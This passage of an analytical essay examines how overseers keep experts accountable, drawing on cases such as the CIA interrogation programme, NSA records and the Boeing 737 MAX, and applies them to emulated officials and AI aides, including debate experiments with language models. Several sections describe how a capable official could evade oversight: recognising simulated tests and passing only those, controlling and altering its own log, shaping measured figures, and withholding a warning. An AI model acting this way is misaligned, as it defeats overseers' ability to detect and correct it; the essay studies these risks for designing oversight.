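Lobbyists on both sides spent most of their time with members who already agreed with them. Industry lobbyists contacted allies almost six times as often as opponents. This makes more sense if lobbyists are supplying labour than if they are trying to change minds. They said they analysed data, made research understandable and drafted questions for hearings. One described "panic calls" from young congressional staff who needed questions just before a hearing.

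The help seems to have worked. Hall and Miler estimate that a typical ally of industry made about 2.5 points against the rule with no contact from industry lobbyists, and about 4 after 30 contacts. For a typical supporter of the rule, 30 contacts with health and environmental groups raised the number of points in its favor from about 1 to almost 4. Campaign donations had no detectable effect.

Lobbyists might have contacted the members they expected to be most active. Statistical tests found no sign of this, but a sample of 51 members in one unusually prominent dispute can't rule it out. The number of points also doesn't show whether they were good or whether they influenced the EPA.

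Borrowed expertise therefore appears to increase oversight, but whoever provides it influences what legislators examine. Industry lobbyists made about twice as many contacts as the other side and gave committee leaders particularly effective help. A member who relied on a lobbyist for questions probably could not tell which ones the lobbyist had left out, whereas a member with good staff could have checked both sides' claims.

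### What a non-expert needs from staff

The loyalty of staff depends largely on who can hire and fire them. OTA's director answered to a board of legislators, but the president nominates the head of GAO, subject to Senate approval, even though GAO's main job is to check the president's administration. In 2025 Senator Patty Murray proposed an amendment to let Congress appoint GAO's head, but withdrew it. GAO has had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro left that year.

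An agency that serves a whole legislature can end up without defenders. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) worked most closely with the 12 members of its board, and critics said that few other members of Congress had much reason to care about it. A committee's own staff have more powerful backing, but members of the other party may not believe them. The Republicans who dissented from the Senate Intelligence Committee's study of CIA interrogation complained about both the majority's staff and the CIA.

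Loyal staff also need access to information that the agency has not selected for them. The Senate's investigators learned far more from the CIA's cables than senators had from briefings. GAO, with its thousands of trained auditors, is the largest group of independent experts that Congress employs, but in 2017 it still could not examine intelligence programmes if the work touched on sources and methods. According to Johnson and Wieder, the intelligence committees themselves had chosen this restriction.

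Finally, staff have to explain what they find to people who will never be experts. Jon Peha, an engineering professor, argued in 2006 that the National Academies could not replace OTA because their panels usually try to agree on a recommendation. Many legislators would rather see the advantages and disadvantages of each option and choose for themselves. Seeing these also lets a member question the adviser instead of having to take a bare recommendation on trust.

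The National Academy of Public Administration recommended that GAO and the Congressional Research Service produce more advice. Because somebody in the legislature must have time to read it, the Academy also proposed a small office to help committees recruit their own science advisers, who could tell members which parts of a long report mattered for the next vote.

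## What the cases share, and what changes when the official is an emulation

A legislature that hires its own science advisers has someone on its side who understands the work. The eight cases suggest that an overseer also needs independent information, results early enough to act on, insiders able and willing to speak, and a sanction milder than abolishing the office. Information counts as independent here if the overseen did not prepare it for the overseer, so the CIA's cables count but its briefings don't.

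The table runs roughly from the better outcomes to the worse. Its entries are judgements, and hindsight may well colour them.

| Case | Information not from the overseen | Results visible in time | Insiders able and willing to speak | Someone on the overseer's side who understands | Sanction short of abolition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central banks | Yes: official price statistics | Yes, but over years | Partly: published votes | Yes: outside economists | Yes: public letters, removal |
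| Hospital waiting times | Partly in England; not at first in Phoenix | Yes, within months | In Phoenix, when investigators asked | Partly: auditors | Yes: ratings, bonuses, jobs |
| Inspectors general | Yes: files, tapes, interviews | Varied | Yes, at some risk | Partly | No: they can only recommend |
| Legislatures that lost experts | Partly: outside scientists, lobbyists | Varied | Unknown | Less than before | Yes: budgets and laws |
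| NSA telephone records | No | No | Late: government lawyers in 2009 | No | Yes: limits on searches |
| CIA interrogation | Not until staff read the cables | No | To the inspector general, not to Congress | Few members | Weak: other committees controlled the money |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Little | No, until a crash | Only inside Boeing | Too few engineers | Yes, but late |
| Japan's nuclear regulator before 2011 | Little | No, until the accident | Rarely: officials exposed one who did | Too few specialists | Yes, but unused |

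### What separates the better outcomes from the worse

The cases differ most clearly in whether overseers had independent information and could see the results. Anyone can look up the inflation rate, and English patients could say how long they had waited. The surveillance court, the intelligence committees, the FAA and Japan's nuclear regulator relied mostly on what the organizations they oversaw chose to tell them, and the harm was either secret or had not happened yet.

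Formal power made less difference. The surveillance court could refuse the NSA's applications, the FAA could withhold a certificate, and the Japanese regulator could have ordered new tsunami defences. The court and the FAA didn't know they had a reason to act, while the Japanese regulator knew about part of the danger and put off dealing with it.

Insiders had doubts in several of the worst cases. CIA officers reported their doubts to the agency's inspector general, and Boeing's representatives raised questions internally about the software. A warning did more good when it reached an outside body with the power to act, as when a whistleblower told Japan's new regulator about Chubu Electric's earthquake figures.

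Technical understanding decided the outcome less often than the size of the expertise gap would suggest. Senate staff needed no technical training to see from the cables that the CIA's briefings were wrong, and a judge could have exposed the problem with the NSA's alert list by checking one number on it. Technical understanding did matter in the Madoff case, where the responsible SEC office had a detailed complaint but nobody who saw which phone call would settle it.

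Central banks and hospitals also do work that is unusually easy to measure, so the table can't show whether the FAA or the intelligence committees would have done as well with better information.

### Most of these cases became famous because they failed

Most of the evidence about the CIA, the NSA, Boeing, Fukushima, the Phoenix hospital and Madoff came out because of a scandal, a leak or a disaster. Programmes that run quietly and harm no one are rarely investigated as closely. Some of them may have lacked the same conditions as the failed cases, so it is risky to infer that a missing condition caused a failure.

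Suppose 1,000 government programmes need oversight, and half of them lack independent information. If 2% of those 500 end in disaster and 0.4% of the other 500 do, there are 12 disasters, 10 of them in programmes that lacked independent information. An investigator who studied those 12 might conclude that oversight without independent information is hopeless, although 490 of the 500 programmes that lacked it did not end in disaster.

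In this example the missing condition makes disaster five times as likely, but nobody could work that out from the 12 disasters alone. The same difficulty arises in aviation, where the system of delegation that certified the 737 MAX also certified many aircraft with excellent safety records. Better evidence comes from comparisons that don't depend on a scandal, such as England against Scotland or states with term limits against states without them.

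### How speed would affect oversight

Nobody has observed an emulated official, so any claim about how overseers would cope with one is inferred from cases like these and from a small speculative literature. The most detailed work in that literature, *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), assumes that emulations are cheap to make and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and applies standard social science to work out how such a world would run. Its forecasts therefore describe an economy more than a government office under law.

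Hanson expects typical emulations to run at about 1,000 times human speed, at a cost roughly proportional to speed. Typical speeds would rise at first, so early officials might be much slower. The table converts familiar intervals into the time an emulated official would experience.

| Calendar interval | At 10 times human speed | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-second pause before an answer | 20 seconds | 3 minutes | 33 minutes |
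| One-hour hearing | 10 hours | 4 days | 42 days |
| Seven-day deadline for passing on a serious report | 70 days | 1.9 years | 19 years |
| 90-day renewal of a court order | 2.5 years | 25 years | 246 years |
| A year, for interest rates to affect prices | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |

At the highest speed, an official would live through about 246 years between one renewal and the next. Hanson thinks minds become inflexible with experience, so an emulation can no longer compete with younger ones after a few subjective centuries. He had earlier suggested, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), that emulations might eventually go mad or lose the ability to learn. If he is right, a judge who approved an official in January might face the same official at the end of a very long career in April.

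If the court set the renewal period in subjective time instead, 90 subjective days would pass in a little over two hours, and the judge would have to hold 11 hearings a day.

Time limits on power have the same problem. Rost discusses several precedents, including the Roman dictator, whom the Senate appointed in an emergency for no more than six months. Cincinnatus, the most famous, won his war and resigned after 16 days. For an emulated dictator running at 1,000 times human speed, six months would be 500 subjective years, and 16 days would be almost 44.

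For the official, speed also lengthens the wait between acting and seeing the result, because the economy responds no faster than before. An overseer might need 16 quarterly inflation figures to tell a mildly bad central banker from an unlucky one. By then the official would have experienced 4,000 years, so it would hardly make sense to judge the person who made the first decision. In work with quick results, speed could help the overseer. An official who handled benefit claims could decide several years' worth in a day, and a pattern of errors might be visible within a week.

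Speeding up an official would weaken random inspections less than it would weaken deadlines. If an official breaks a rule in 5% of decisions, a reviewer who checks 50 at random has a 92% chance of catching at least one violation, whether the official made a thousand decisions or a million. But the reviewer would probably miss a single disastrous decision. An official who made one decision each subjective day would make 90,000 between renewals, and 50 checks would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of including the disastrous one.

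The simplest answer may be to run the official more slowly. Since speed depends on hardware, an inspector could enforce a limit by counting machines and measuring electricity, without understanding the official's work. This would lose some of the benefit of emulating an official, and a government that feared faster rivals might not accept it.

### An office staffed by copies

The owner of an emulation can copy it, including its memories and habits. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a government that saves one trusted emulation and fills its army, civil service and police with copies that all think alike. Each copy works only briefly before the government replaces it with a fresh copy of the saved version, so its views have no time to drift. Shulman notes that such a workforce could enforce either a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent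 totalitarianism.

Staffing an office with copies of one person would remove much of the ordinary principal-agent problem inside it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that tasks today can only go to humans, whose goals often differ from those of the person delegating. But those differences also produce whistleblowers, and an office of copies might contain nobody who objects to what the office is doing.

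As a rough calculation, suppose each of the about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit had an independent 1 in 500 chance of taking a serious concern to the FAA. The chance that at least one would do so is 95%. If all 1,500 were copies of one person, in the same state of mind and with the same evidence, they would all speak or all stay silent, and the chance would be 1 in 500. With copies of ten different people, it would be only 2%. An overseer should therefore care much more about how many different people an office's employees were copied from than about how many employees it has.

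Real copies would differ more than this. They would hold different posts, and only some would see the evidence. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman, Hanson argues that copies with different tasks adapt to them, that their values may diverge too, and that finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. An office that allowed only short-lived copies of one central emulation would also lose much of what its workers learned. In his 1994 article, Hanson adds that identical twins raised together differ more than those raised apart, and suggests that an emulation with a million copies might try even harder to be an individual.

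However, Hanson also expects emulations to trust copies of themselves more than we trust our families, and groups of copies to discourage arguments among members. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book, reports that he thinks emulation society would be much more conformist than ours. He also thinks favouritism among copies would be a worse problem than human nepotism and could make expert opinion less reliable. That would be a serious problem for an overseer whose emulated auditors were copies of the official.

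Whether dissent appears may depend mostly on who controls the resets. The CIA interrogator who wrote that the programme was heading for a train wreck had watched it for some time. A copy that returns to its saved state every evening cannot build up doubts from one day to the next. Resets could also remove a witness as thoroughly as the CIA removed evidence by destroying its tapes. An overseer would therefore want the office to keep each copy's final state and to let some copies run long enough to change their minds.

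Shulman's proposal for enforcing treaties between distrustful countries suggests another remedy. Each country would contribute copies of its own trusted emulation to a joint monitoring team, and each member of the team would have an independent way to alert the world. A legislature could adapt this by requiring a public office to use copies of several people, including some chosen by the opposition. The office might be less efficient because its members would disagree.

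### What dismissal would mean

Human officials fear dismissal because they would lose their income, their reputation and years of their career. An emulation might have less to lose. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) raises the prospect of backup copies and "digital immortality". Hanson thinks emulations would not regard the end of a short-lived copy as death, since other copies would carry on and lose only the memory of one task. An official with a thousand copies in other jobs might be quite willing to risk losing one of them.

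Overseers could respond by punishing the whole group. In 1994 Hanson suggested holding all copies responsible for the crime of one, with fines where possible. Suppose a copy could gain two years' salary by abusing its office, but has a 10% chance of being caught and dismissed, which would cost it ten years' salary. The expected loss is one year's salary, so the abuse pays. If 100 copies would all lose their jobs, and the guilty one cares about the others as much as about itself, the expected loss rises to 100 years' salary.

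Collective punishment would make the shortage of whistleblowers worse, because any copy that reported another would also end its own career. Exempting the copy that reports would help. Collective punishment might also become too disruptive to use. If copies of one person run an entire department, dismissing them all would shut it down, and the overseer would have no milder sanction left. Similarly, the surveillance court hesitated to stop the NSA's collection because the government insisted that the records were vital.

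Dismissal might instead be a greater threat to an emulation than to a human. An emulation thinks only while somebody supplies hardware and electricity, so an official without a backup or another income could lose its life along with its post. Whoever controlled the machines could use that threat. If the president controlled them, an emulated inspector general might be far more timid than the human ones whom Trump dismissed in January 2025. If emulations can suffer, the threat would also be cruel.

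An overseer could impose two intermediate sanctions that have no human equivalent: reducing an official's speed, or restoring the version the overseer originally approved. Restoring that version would undo gradual corruption, but the official would have the same character as before and might make the same choice again in the same circumstances.

### Testing and recording an official

Emulation could also give overseers information that no court or committee has ever had. Shulman suggests that, before an appointment, examiners could put copies of a candidate through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observe the software directly, to learn where the candidate's loyalties lie. The copies might not know they were being tested, as human nominees usually do.

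The tests could continue after the emulation takes office. Hanson expects emulations to accept occasional periods in simulations they can't distinguish from reality, and to behave especially well in unusual situations because they suspect a test. If one bribe in 100 is real, accepting one is worthwhile only if the bribe is worth more than 99 times the penalty for failing a test. But the simulation must be good enough to fool an official who may be faster and cleverer than its designers. An official who could recognise the tests would pass all of them, much as Harold Shipman might have kept his patients' death rate below a known threshold.

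An overseer could also keep a complete record of what the official did. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. At 1,000 times human speed, that means a copy every 0.3 seconds, or 288,000 a day. At one petabyte each, the low end of the estimated memory for a human-scale model, a day's copies would fill 288 exabytes. It would probably be cheaper to save a copy now and then, record everything the official sees and hears in between, and rerun the software when a question arises. The rerun would match the original only if the record also included any random events in the software.

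Saved copies could answer questions that investigators could not in several of the eight cases. *Rules*, a chapter of Hanson's book, suggests consulting a copy from just before a disputed event to learn what the emulation knew and intended. At the NSA, this might have shown whether the lawyer who drafted the first report to the court believed it was true. Hanson also thinks that emulations could read one another's surface thoughts. This might offset a disadvantage he noted in 1994, that an emulation could control its artificial face more deliberately than a human can and so deceive people more easily.

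A complete record would be much better than the paper in the Phoenix clerks' drawers, but somebody would have to read it. Senate staff took almost four years to go through about six million pages of CIA records. An emulated official who ran at 1,000 times human speed and wrote 20 pages each subjective day would produce that many in 300 days. Overseers would have to read samples, or have machines or emulated staff read the record for them.

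The overseer would also need to hold the record itself. The CIA searched the Senate committee's files on a network the agency had set up. An official that controlled its own log could alter entries or learn which ones the overseer was reading.

The other advantage is that an emulated human's motives would be familiar. Most of what went wrong in the eight cases involved loyalty, ambition, fear, embarrassment or a wish to get on with the job, and an overseer would know to look for these in an emulation. The record of human institutions should therefore be a better guide to emulations than to other forms of AI. The caution from 80,000 Hours that these motives might not last in a digital environment matters more when the emulation runs at high speed, because the official would have centuries to change between reviews.

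### Rost's argument that the checks fail together

Rost argues that a wide enough gap in ability does more than make each check harder. He divides accountability into three parts: transparency, which means that outsiders can see what an institution does and why; answerability, which means that the institution must justify its decisions to a suitable body; and the possibility of sanctions for poor performance.

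In a central bank, the three parts of oversight (records, justification and sanction) work separately. The bank's reasoning may be obscure, but legislators can still question the governor and eventually replace them. Rost thinks that a radical gap in ability removes this safety margin, because all three parts depend on the overseer's ability to judge performance independently. An overseer without that ability can't make sense of the records, tell a good justification from a bad one, or know when a sanction is due. A sufficiently capable official may also be able to evade the sanction.

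The problem remains when overseers measure results. An official who greatly outperforms its overseers may foresee how they will measure success and shape the figures. It may also be the only one who can tell whether the measure still reflects what people care about. English hospital managers knew that follow-up appointments had no target, but an outside expert could have discovered this. Rost worries about cases in which no outsider could make such a discovery.

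He sets no exact threshold between a bounded gap and a radical one. The gap is radical once the overseer's ability to evaluate is too weak to sustain the mechanisms that existing institutions use. Across a radical gap, checks that rely on evaluation therefore fail almost by definition, so the argument depends heavily on whether the gap with a particular official is radical.

### Is an emulated official a bounded or a radical case?

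Rost considers an artificial system that substantially surpasses every human and human institution across a broad range of government work. He does not discuss emulations, but his distinction between opaque and incomprehensible reasoning helps classify them. Reasoning is opaque if outsiders can't access it. His example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, whose developer kept its workings a trade secret. Reasoning is incomprehensible if people couldn't follow it even with full access.

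Rost writes that a diligent reader could in principle follow a judge's 200-page opinion, even if it is difficult, because judge and citizen share a cognitive architecture. An unmodified emulation would share that architecture too. Its neurons might be opaque, but it could explain its reasons in terms that other people use, and a human expert with enough time could check them. Rost also observes that replacing personnel has no equivalent when the official isn't a person, but a legislature could replace an emulation with an emulation of somebody else.

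The difficulty is finding enough time. Suppose an official spends a subjective year on a plan, and a human expert can check the plan in a tenth of the time it took to write. At 1,000 times human speed, the official finishes in under nine hours and the expert needs more than five weeks. It would take 100 experts to keep up. The general rule is

checkers needed = speed-up factor × (time to check ÷ time to produce) × number of copies.

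One expert could keep up with one official running at 10 times human speed. At 1,000 times human speed, an office of 1,000 copies would need 100,000 experts. The same ratio, one expert for every ten officials working at human speed, implies that the FAA would have needed 150 people to check everything Boeing's 1,500 representatives did. The office that supervised them had 45.

An emulation that is merely fast therefore seems to be a bounded case for any single decision and close to a radical one for its work as a whole. Overseers could still understand whatever they chose to examine, a considerable advantage over the case of Rost's superintelligence, but they would have to choose well what to examine.

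An emulation that is also cleverer than any human is harder to classify. Hanson doubts that anyone could usefully reorganise an emulated brain beyond a limited set of adjustments, because brains are so complex and poorly understood. Shulman describes how experimenters could get around this by trying different training or software changes on thousands or millions of copies, building on the best and deleting the rest. He expects most alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but the occasional improvements could accumulate. Competition might also push people to adopt changes that risked insanity or altered values. If Shulman is right, an office that began as a bounded case could become a radical one, and the official's motives would become less familiar as it did.

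The official's powers could grow too. Rost expects legislatures to give more tasks to an official who performs well, crises to justify actions outside the official's mandate, and unclear boundaries to allow expansion in the name of coordination. With emulations, each expansion would be easier to staff, since the office could copy its best worker instead of recruiting and training another.

### Did the checks fail independently in the eight cases?

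The three checks work fairly separately in central banks. They were also separate in Japan, where the regulator received some information about the tsunami danger but failed to act on it. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also knew about more problems than they acted on.

In other cases the checks failed together, even though everyone involved was human. All the bodies that examined the CIA's interrogation programme depended on the agency for at least some of their facts. For more than two years, one false description of the alert list undermined the surveillance court's reports, hearings and power to refuse permission. At the FAA, Boeing's account of the software misled both the engineers who certified the aircraft and the board that decided what pilots should learn.

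One of Rost's own examples fits this pattern. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, national supervisors worked separately, banks held too little capital, and nobody watched the system as a whole. He describes these as correlated failures that amplified one another. Regulators may have understood less than bankers did, but the gap was bounded.

Checks that share a source of information can therefore fail together, even when the overseers and the official are roughly equal in ability. This makes Rost's contrast between bounded and radical gaps too sharp. An emulated official of ordinary intelligence could defeat every check at once if it controlled the log that all its overseers used.

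The gap in ability matters more once the overseers have the facts. Senate staff who read the cables could see that the briefings were false, and the surveillance court imposed strict limits within weeks of learning about the alert list. If an official's reasoning were beyond any human, the overseers would learn very little from the equivalent of the cables. People could follow the records left by an unmodified emulation, provided the overseers had their own copy and enough readers.

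## Giving human overseers emulated staff

If a human committee can't keep up with an emulated official, it could hire emulations of its own. Its human members would still make every decision, such as whether to approve a plan or dismiss an official. Emulated staff as fast and capable as the officials would read the records, audit the work and explain their findings to the committee. Legislatures already hire human experts to do this. No emulated staff exist, so the evidence on whether they would help comes from economic theory and experiments with AI advisers.

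The proposal would largely solve the shortage of checkers. If checking takes a tenth as long as the work itself, an office of 1,000 fast copies would need 100,000 human experts to check it, but only 100 emulated auditors running at the officials' speed.

### The committee still reads at human speed

Those auditors would have to report to people. An aide who runs at 1,000 times human speed and writes 2,000 words per subjective day produces 2 million words per calendar day. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 120,000 words in an eight-hour day, or 6% of that. It would take 17 full-time readers to keep up with one aide and almost 1,700 to keep up with 100.

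The aide therefore chooses what the overseer sees. A daily summary of 2,000 words would leave out 99.9% of what the aide wrote, and the committee couldn't tell from the summary whether the missing part mattered. Members of Congress who take their questions from lobbyists have the same difficulty, but they can read the rest of the file if they have time.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can always overrule a subordinate. But a boss who knows little about the options will usually approve what the subordinate recommends, because her own choice might turn out much worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

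In their model, several projects look identical until somebody studies them. The boss learns enough to choose for herself with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed boss picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth α*B* to her on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their aims agree. Leaving aside the effort of studying the projects, the boss expects to gain

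*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

Suppose a committee understands 6% of its decisions well enough to choose for itself, and its aides understand 95%. The aides then effectively make 89% of the decisions. If those decisions give the committee 80% of the possible benefit (α = 0.8), it gets 77% of what it would gain by understanding everything. Doubling its own understanding to 12% would raise this only to 78%, while finding aides with an α of 0.9 would raise it to 86%. The committee would therefore do better to choose its staff carefully than to read a little more, although it can't observe α directly.

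Real authority also shifts to subordinates when the boss is overloaded, when decisions are urgent, and when several bosses share control. A legislative committee that oversees a fast official would have all three problems. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it. But subordinates work harder when they don't expect the boss to overrule them, so a committee that second-guessed everything might get less from its aides. It might do better to pick a few important questions and study them thoroughly.

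Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the same distinction to AI advice. He argues that an AI system can acquire real authority by setting the list of options and describing the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off on every decision.

Even aides who want exactly what the committee wants may fail to prevent harm if the committee doesn't know when to listen to them. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse operator who supervises a robot designed to share her goals. The robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. The operator thinks there is a 70% chance that this is safe, in which case she would gain 430 points, and a 30% chance that it will end badly, in which case she would lose 840. On average she would gain 49 points, so she lets it go ahead.

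The robot's sensors show that the shelf will collapse. But the robot loses 100 points if it requests a review, and a request wouldn't change the odds the operator relies on. So the robot doesn't ask, and the load falls. If both understood that a request meant the robot had found a danger, the robot would ask and the operator would stop it.

A committee could agree in advance that a certain warning from its aides pauses a decision until a member has looked into it. The aides would have to use this power sparingly, because a one-day pause would last almost three subjective years for an official running at 1,000 times human speed.

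### Whom to copy

Committee members might prefer to staff the office with copies of themselves. A senator's copy would start with the senator's aims, so α would be close to 1. It would also know no more than the senator at first, but it could study quickly. Bob Graham thought a senator needed about four years to learn the basics of intelligence, and a copy could fit those four years into a day and a half.

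The copy would then have four years of experience that the senator did not share. If it disagreed with the senator about a surveillance programme, the senator would have to decide whether the copy had learned something or its values had changed. Copies of members would also bring the committee's party divisions. That could be useful, since each party would have analysts it believed. The Republicans who dissented from the Senate's interrogation study did not have such analysts.

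The methods that can map a brain in enough detail to emulate it also destroy it, so a serving senator could not have an emulated copy unless somebody invented a harmless way to scan. Until then, the committee would have to use emulations of people who had died or had agreed to give up their biological lives.

A trusted auditor would have the necessary skills from the start. The committee could choose somebody with a long public record, test copies of that person in staged situations, and run as many as it needed. But all the copies would share the auditor's blind spots. If five different auditors each have an independent 20% chance of not thinking to look for a particular kind of fraud, the chance that all five overlook it is about 1 in 3,000. For five copies of one auditor, the chance is close to 1 in 5.

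Panels of language models show a similar weakness. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had models read a debate and then discuss which of two statements was true. They told some models to start with a true belief about the general subject and others to start with a false one. When seven copies of one model talked, their accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, a change that could be due to chance. When the seven were drawn from five different models, accuracy rose from 58% to 64%.

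The copies tended to follow the majority whether or not it was right. An outnumbered copy changed its answer 16.5% of the time when it was right, but only 8.6% of the time when it was wrong. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixture may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also gave the mixed panels varied personal backgrounds, and some of the added models may have been better judges. Copies of a person may also behave differently from copies of a language model. Still, the result is a reason to recruit several auditors and make fewer copies of each.

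### Paying two sides to disagree

The committee could instead hire two teams to argue for opposite decisions, as lawyers do in court. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) give an economic reason for this in *Advocates*, and Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain and extend the argument in *Sequential Advocacy*. The argument starts from the fact that an employer often can't check how hard someone searched for evidence, so it has to base the reward on the final decision.

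Suppose a committee must decide whether to expand a programme, cut it or leave it alone. An aide who looks for evidence for expansion has a 50% chance of finding some, as does an aide who looks for evidence for a cut. The committee pays a bonus if the aide's evidence leads it to change the programme. An aide who investigates both sides does twice the work for the same 50% chance of a bonus as an aide who investigates only one, because if both kinds of evidence turn up, they cancel out and the committee leaves the programme alone.

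Two aides with opposite goals would both have a reason to search for evidence. One gets a bonus only if the committee expands the programme, and the other only if the committee cuts it. If both search, each has a 25% chance of finding evidence when the other finds none, so a bonus of just over four times the cost of a search is enough to make both search.

Beniers and colleagues show that this becomes more expensive if evidence arrives in stages. Once one side has found something, the other can at best persuade the committee to leave the programme alone. That earns it no bonus, so it stops looking. The committee can also pay a bonus for leaving the programme alone, but then an aide may collect the money without working. The committee can avoid this problem by having the sides search in turn and setting the second side's bonus after the first has reported. Many European governments prepare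 budgets in a similar order, with spending ministries asking for money before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

The disadvantage of taking turns is delay, which would hardly matter with emulated staff. If each team had 30 subjective days, both could finish in under an hour and a half of real time.

In Beniers and colleagues' model, nobody can forge or hide evidence. Real advocates can, but their opponents have a reason to expose them. That protection would weaken if the committee copied both teams from the same person, because the copies might cooperate.

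Opposing teams could also greatly reduce the amount the committee has to read. In a method that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Debate is efficient with your time*, one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a single step that it claims is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a calculation with *s* steps, each a simple logical operation on two inputs, the judge has to read at most

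log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to locate the disputed step, and the other three bits give its result and its two inputs. A calculation of 2 million steps needs 24 bits, and one a thousand times longer needs only 10 more.

This result assumes that the opponent never misses an error and that the problem divides into steps the judge can check. Whether a sea wall is worth its cost depends partly on judgements that don't divide this way. Correct steps can also deceive when combined, as the selected earthquake waves at the Hamaoka nuclear plant could have. The judge also needs access to the original data, because otherwise both debaters could start from a false record.

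### How well people judge AI debates

AI developers likewise supervise systems that may know more than they do, so researchers have tested debate with language models. Carro and colleagues used human judges as well, as did Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. The judges in both experiments chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

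| Experiment | Help the judges received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | A debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues | A debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

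The 507 people in the 2026 experiments judged claims about little-known scientific topics, such as the safety of "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 debated, taking three short turns each. Individual judges improved by 16 percentage points but ended only 8 points better than guessing. They had also started 10 points below the people who heard a single adviser, so part of their gain may have been a return to the average.

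Groups did best when they voted independently. In a separate condition, discussing the question after reading the debate made no difference to people's accuracy. After debates, 61% of all judgements were correct, compared with 75% of those in which the judge reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgements were that confident, so a committee that acted on those alone would need another way to settle most questions.

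Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they had weaker AI models judge debates, as a committee might do to save money. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a second copy of that model could agree or object, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Compared with hearing only the proposer, debate raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two.

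In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two that did not improve, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked far less once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that an opposing team is useful only if the committee tests its claims.

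A single criticism gave most of the benefit, and removing later rebuttals made no measurable difference. That would suit a committee with little time to read, but the judges in this experiment could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, which a committee often can't.

The 2025 experiment shows how much harm one persuasive adviser can do. Rahman and colleagues asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o, which had access to relevant sources. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge was still right at the end of only 49.3% of these sessions. When the judge started out wrong and the adviser argued for the truth, the judge changed to the right answer in 74.7% of sessions.

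An aide with that much influence over a committee would have real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. But the adviser in the experiment probably misled more often than such an aide would. The researchers assigned it a side at random, so it argued for the wrong answer about half the time, whereas an honest aide would do so only when mistaken. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues let the proposer defend its own answer, and debate still helped in three of the five pairs.

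All these experiments used short questions with known answers. Officials make many decisions that nobody can verify for years, and the gap in ability between them and their overseers might be much larger. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research that compared four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best, but in all four, overseers succeeded less often as the system became stronger. Debate between aides as capable as the official might therefore help a committee a great deal if the official is merely fast, but much less if no human can follow the official's reasoning.

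### Staying loyal for 82 years

The debates in these experiments took minutes, but an aide that ran for 30 days at 1,000 times human speed would live through about 82 years. It might deal with the officials it audited every day and meet the committee only once. Human regulators can come to share the views of an industry's engineers within a few years, so decades with the officials might change an aide's loyalties completely.

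The committee could shorten each run, perhaps stopping an aide after 90 subjective days (a little over two calendar hours) and starting a fresh copy from the version it originally approved. The aide would have little time to change sides, but each copy would have to learn the job again. If learning a case took 30 subjective days, it would take up a third of a 90-day run, compared with 3% of a three-year run. Notes from the previous copy would help, but they would also pass on its mistakes and perhaps the officials' influence.

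As a compromise, the committee could let some aides run for years and check them by giving fresh copies the same files. If an older aide and a fresh copy disagreed, the older aide might have noticed something that takes experience to see, or the officials might have won it over. The committee would still have to work out the reason, but it would know which files to examine.

Making runs shorter to protect loyalty worsens a moral problem, because it ends more copies, and ending a copy may mean killing a person. With 90-day runs, each post would use about 333 copies a month, and an office of 100 auditors would use more than 33,000. Three-year runs would reduce this to about 27 copies a month per post.

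Hanson predicts that emulations would not regard the end of a short-lived copy as death, but they could be wrong. A copy might also change its mind while running, whatever the original person agreed to before the scan. Restoring an earlier version raises a similar worry, since the person who lived through the intervening months would no longer exist.

The committee could store each copy's final state so somebody could wake it later, or let it retire at a slower speed. If the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, a retired copy running at human speed would cost a thousandth as much as a working aide. But at 333 retirements a month, a single post would have about 1,000 retired copies after three months, and together they would cost about as much to run as one working aide.

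### AI assistants will probably come first

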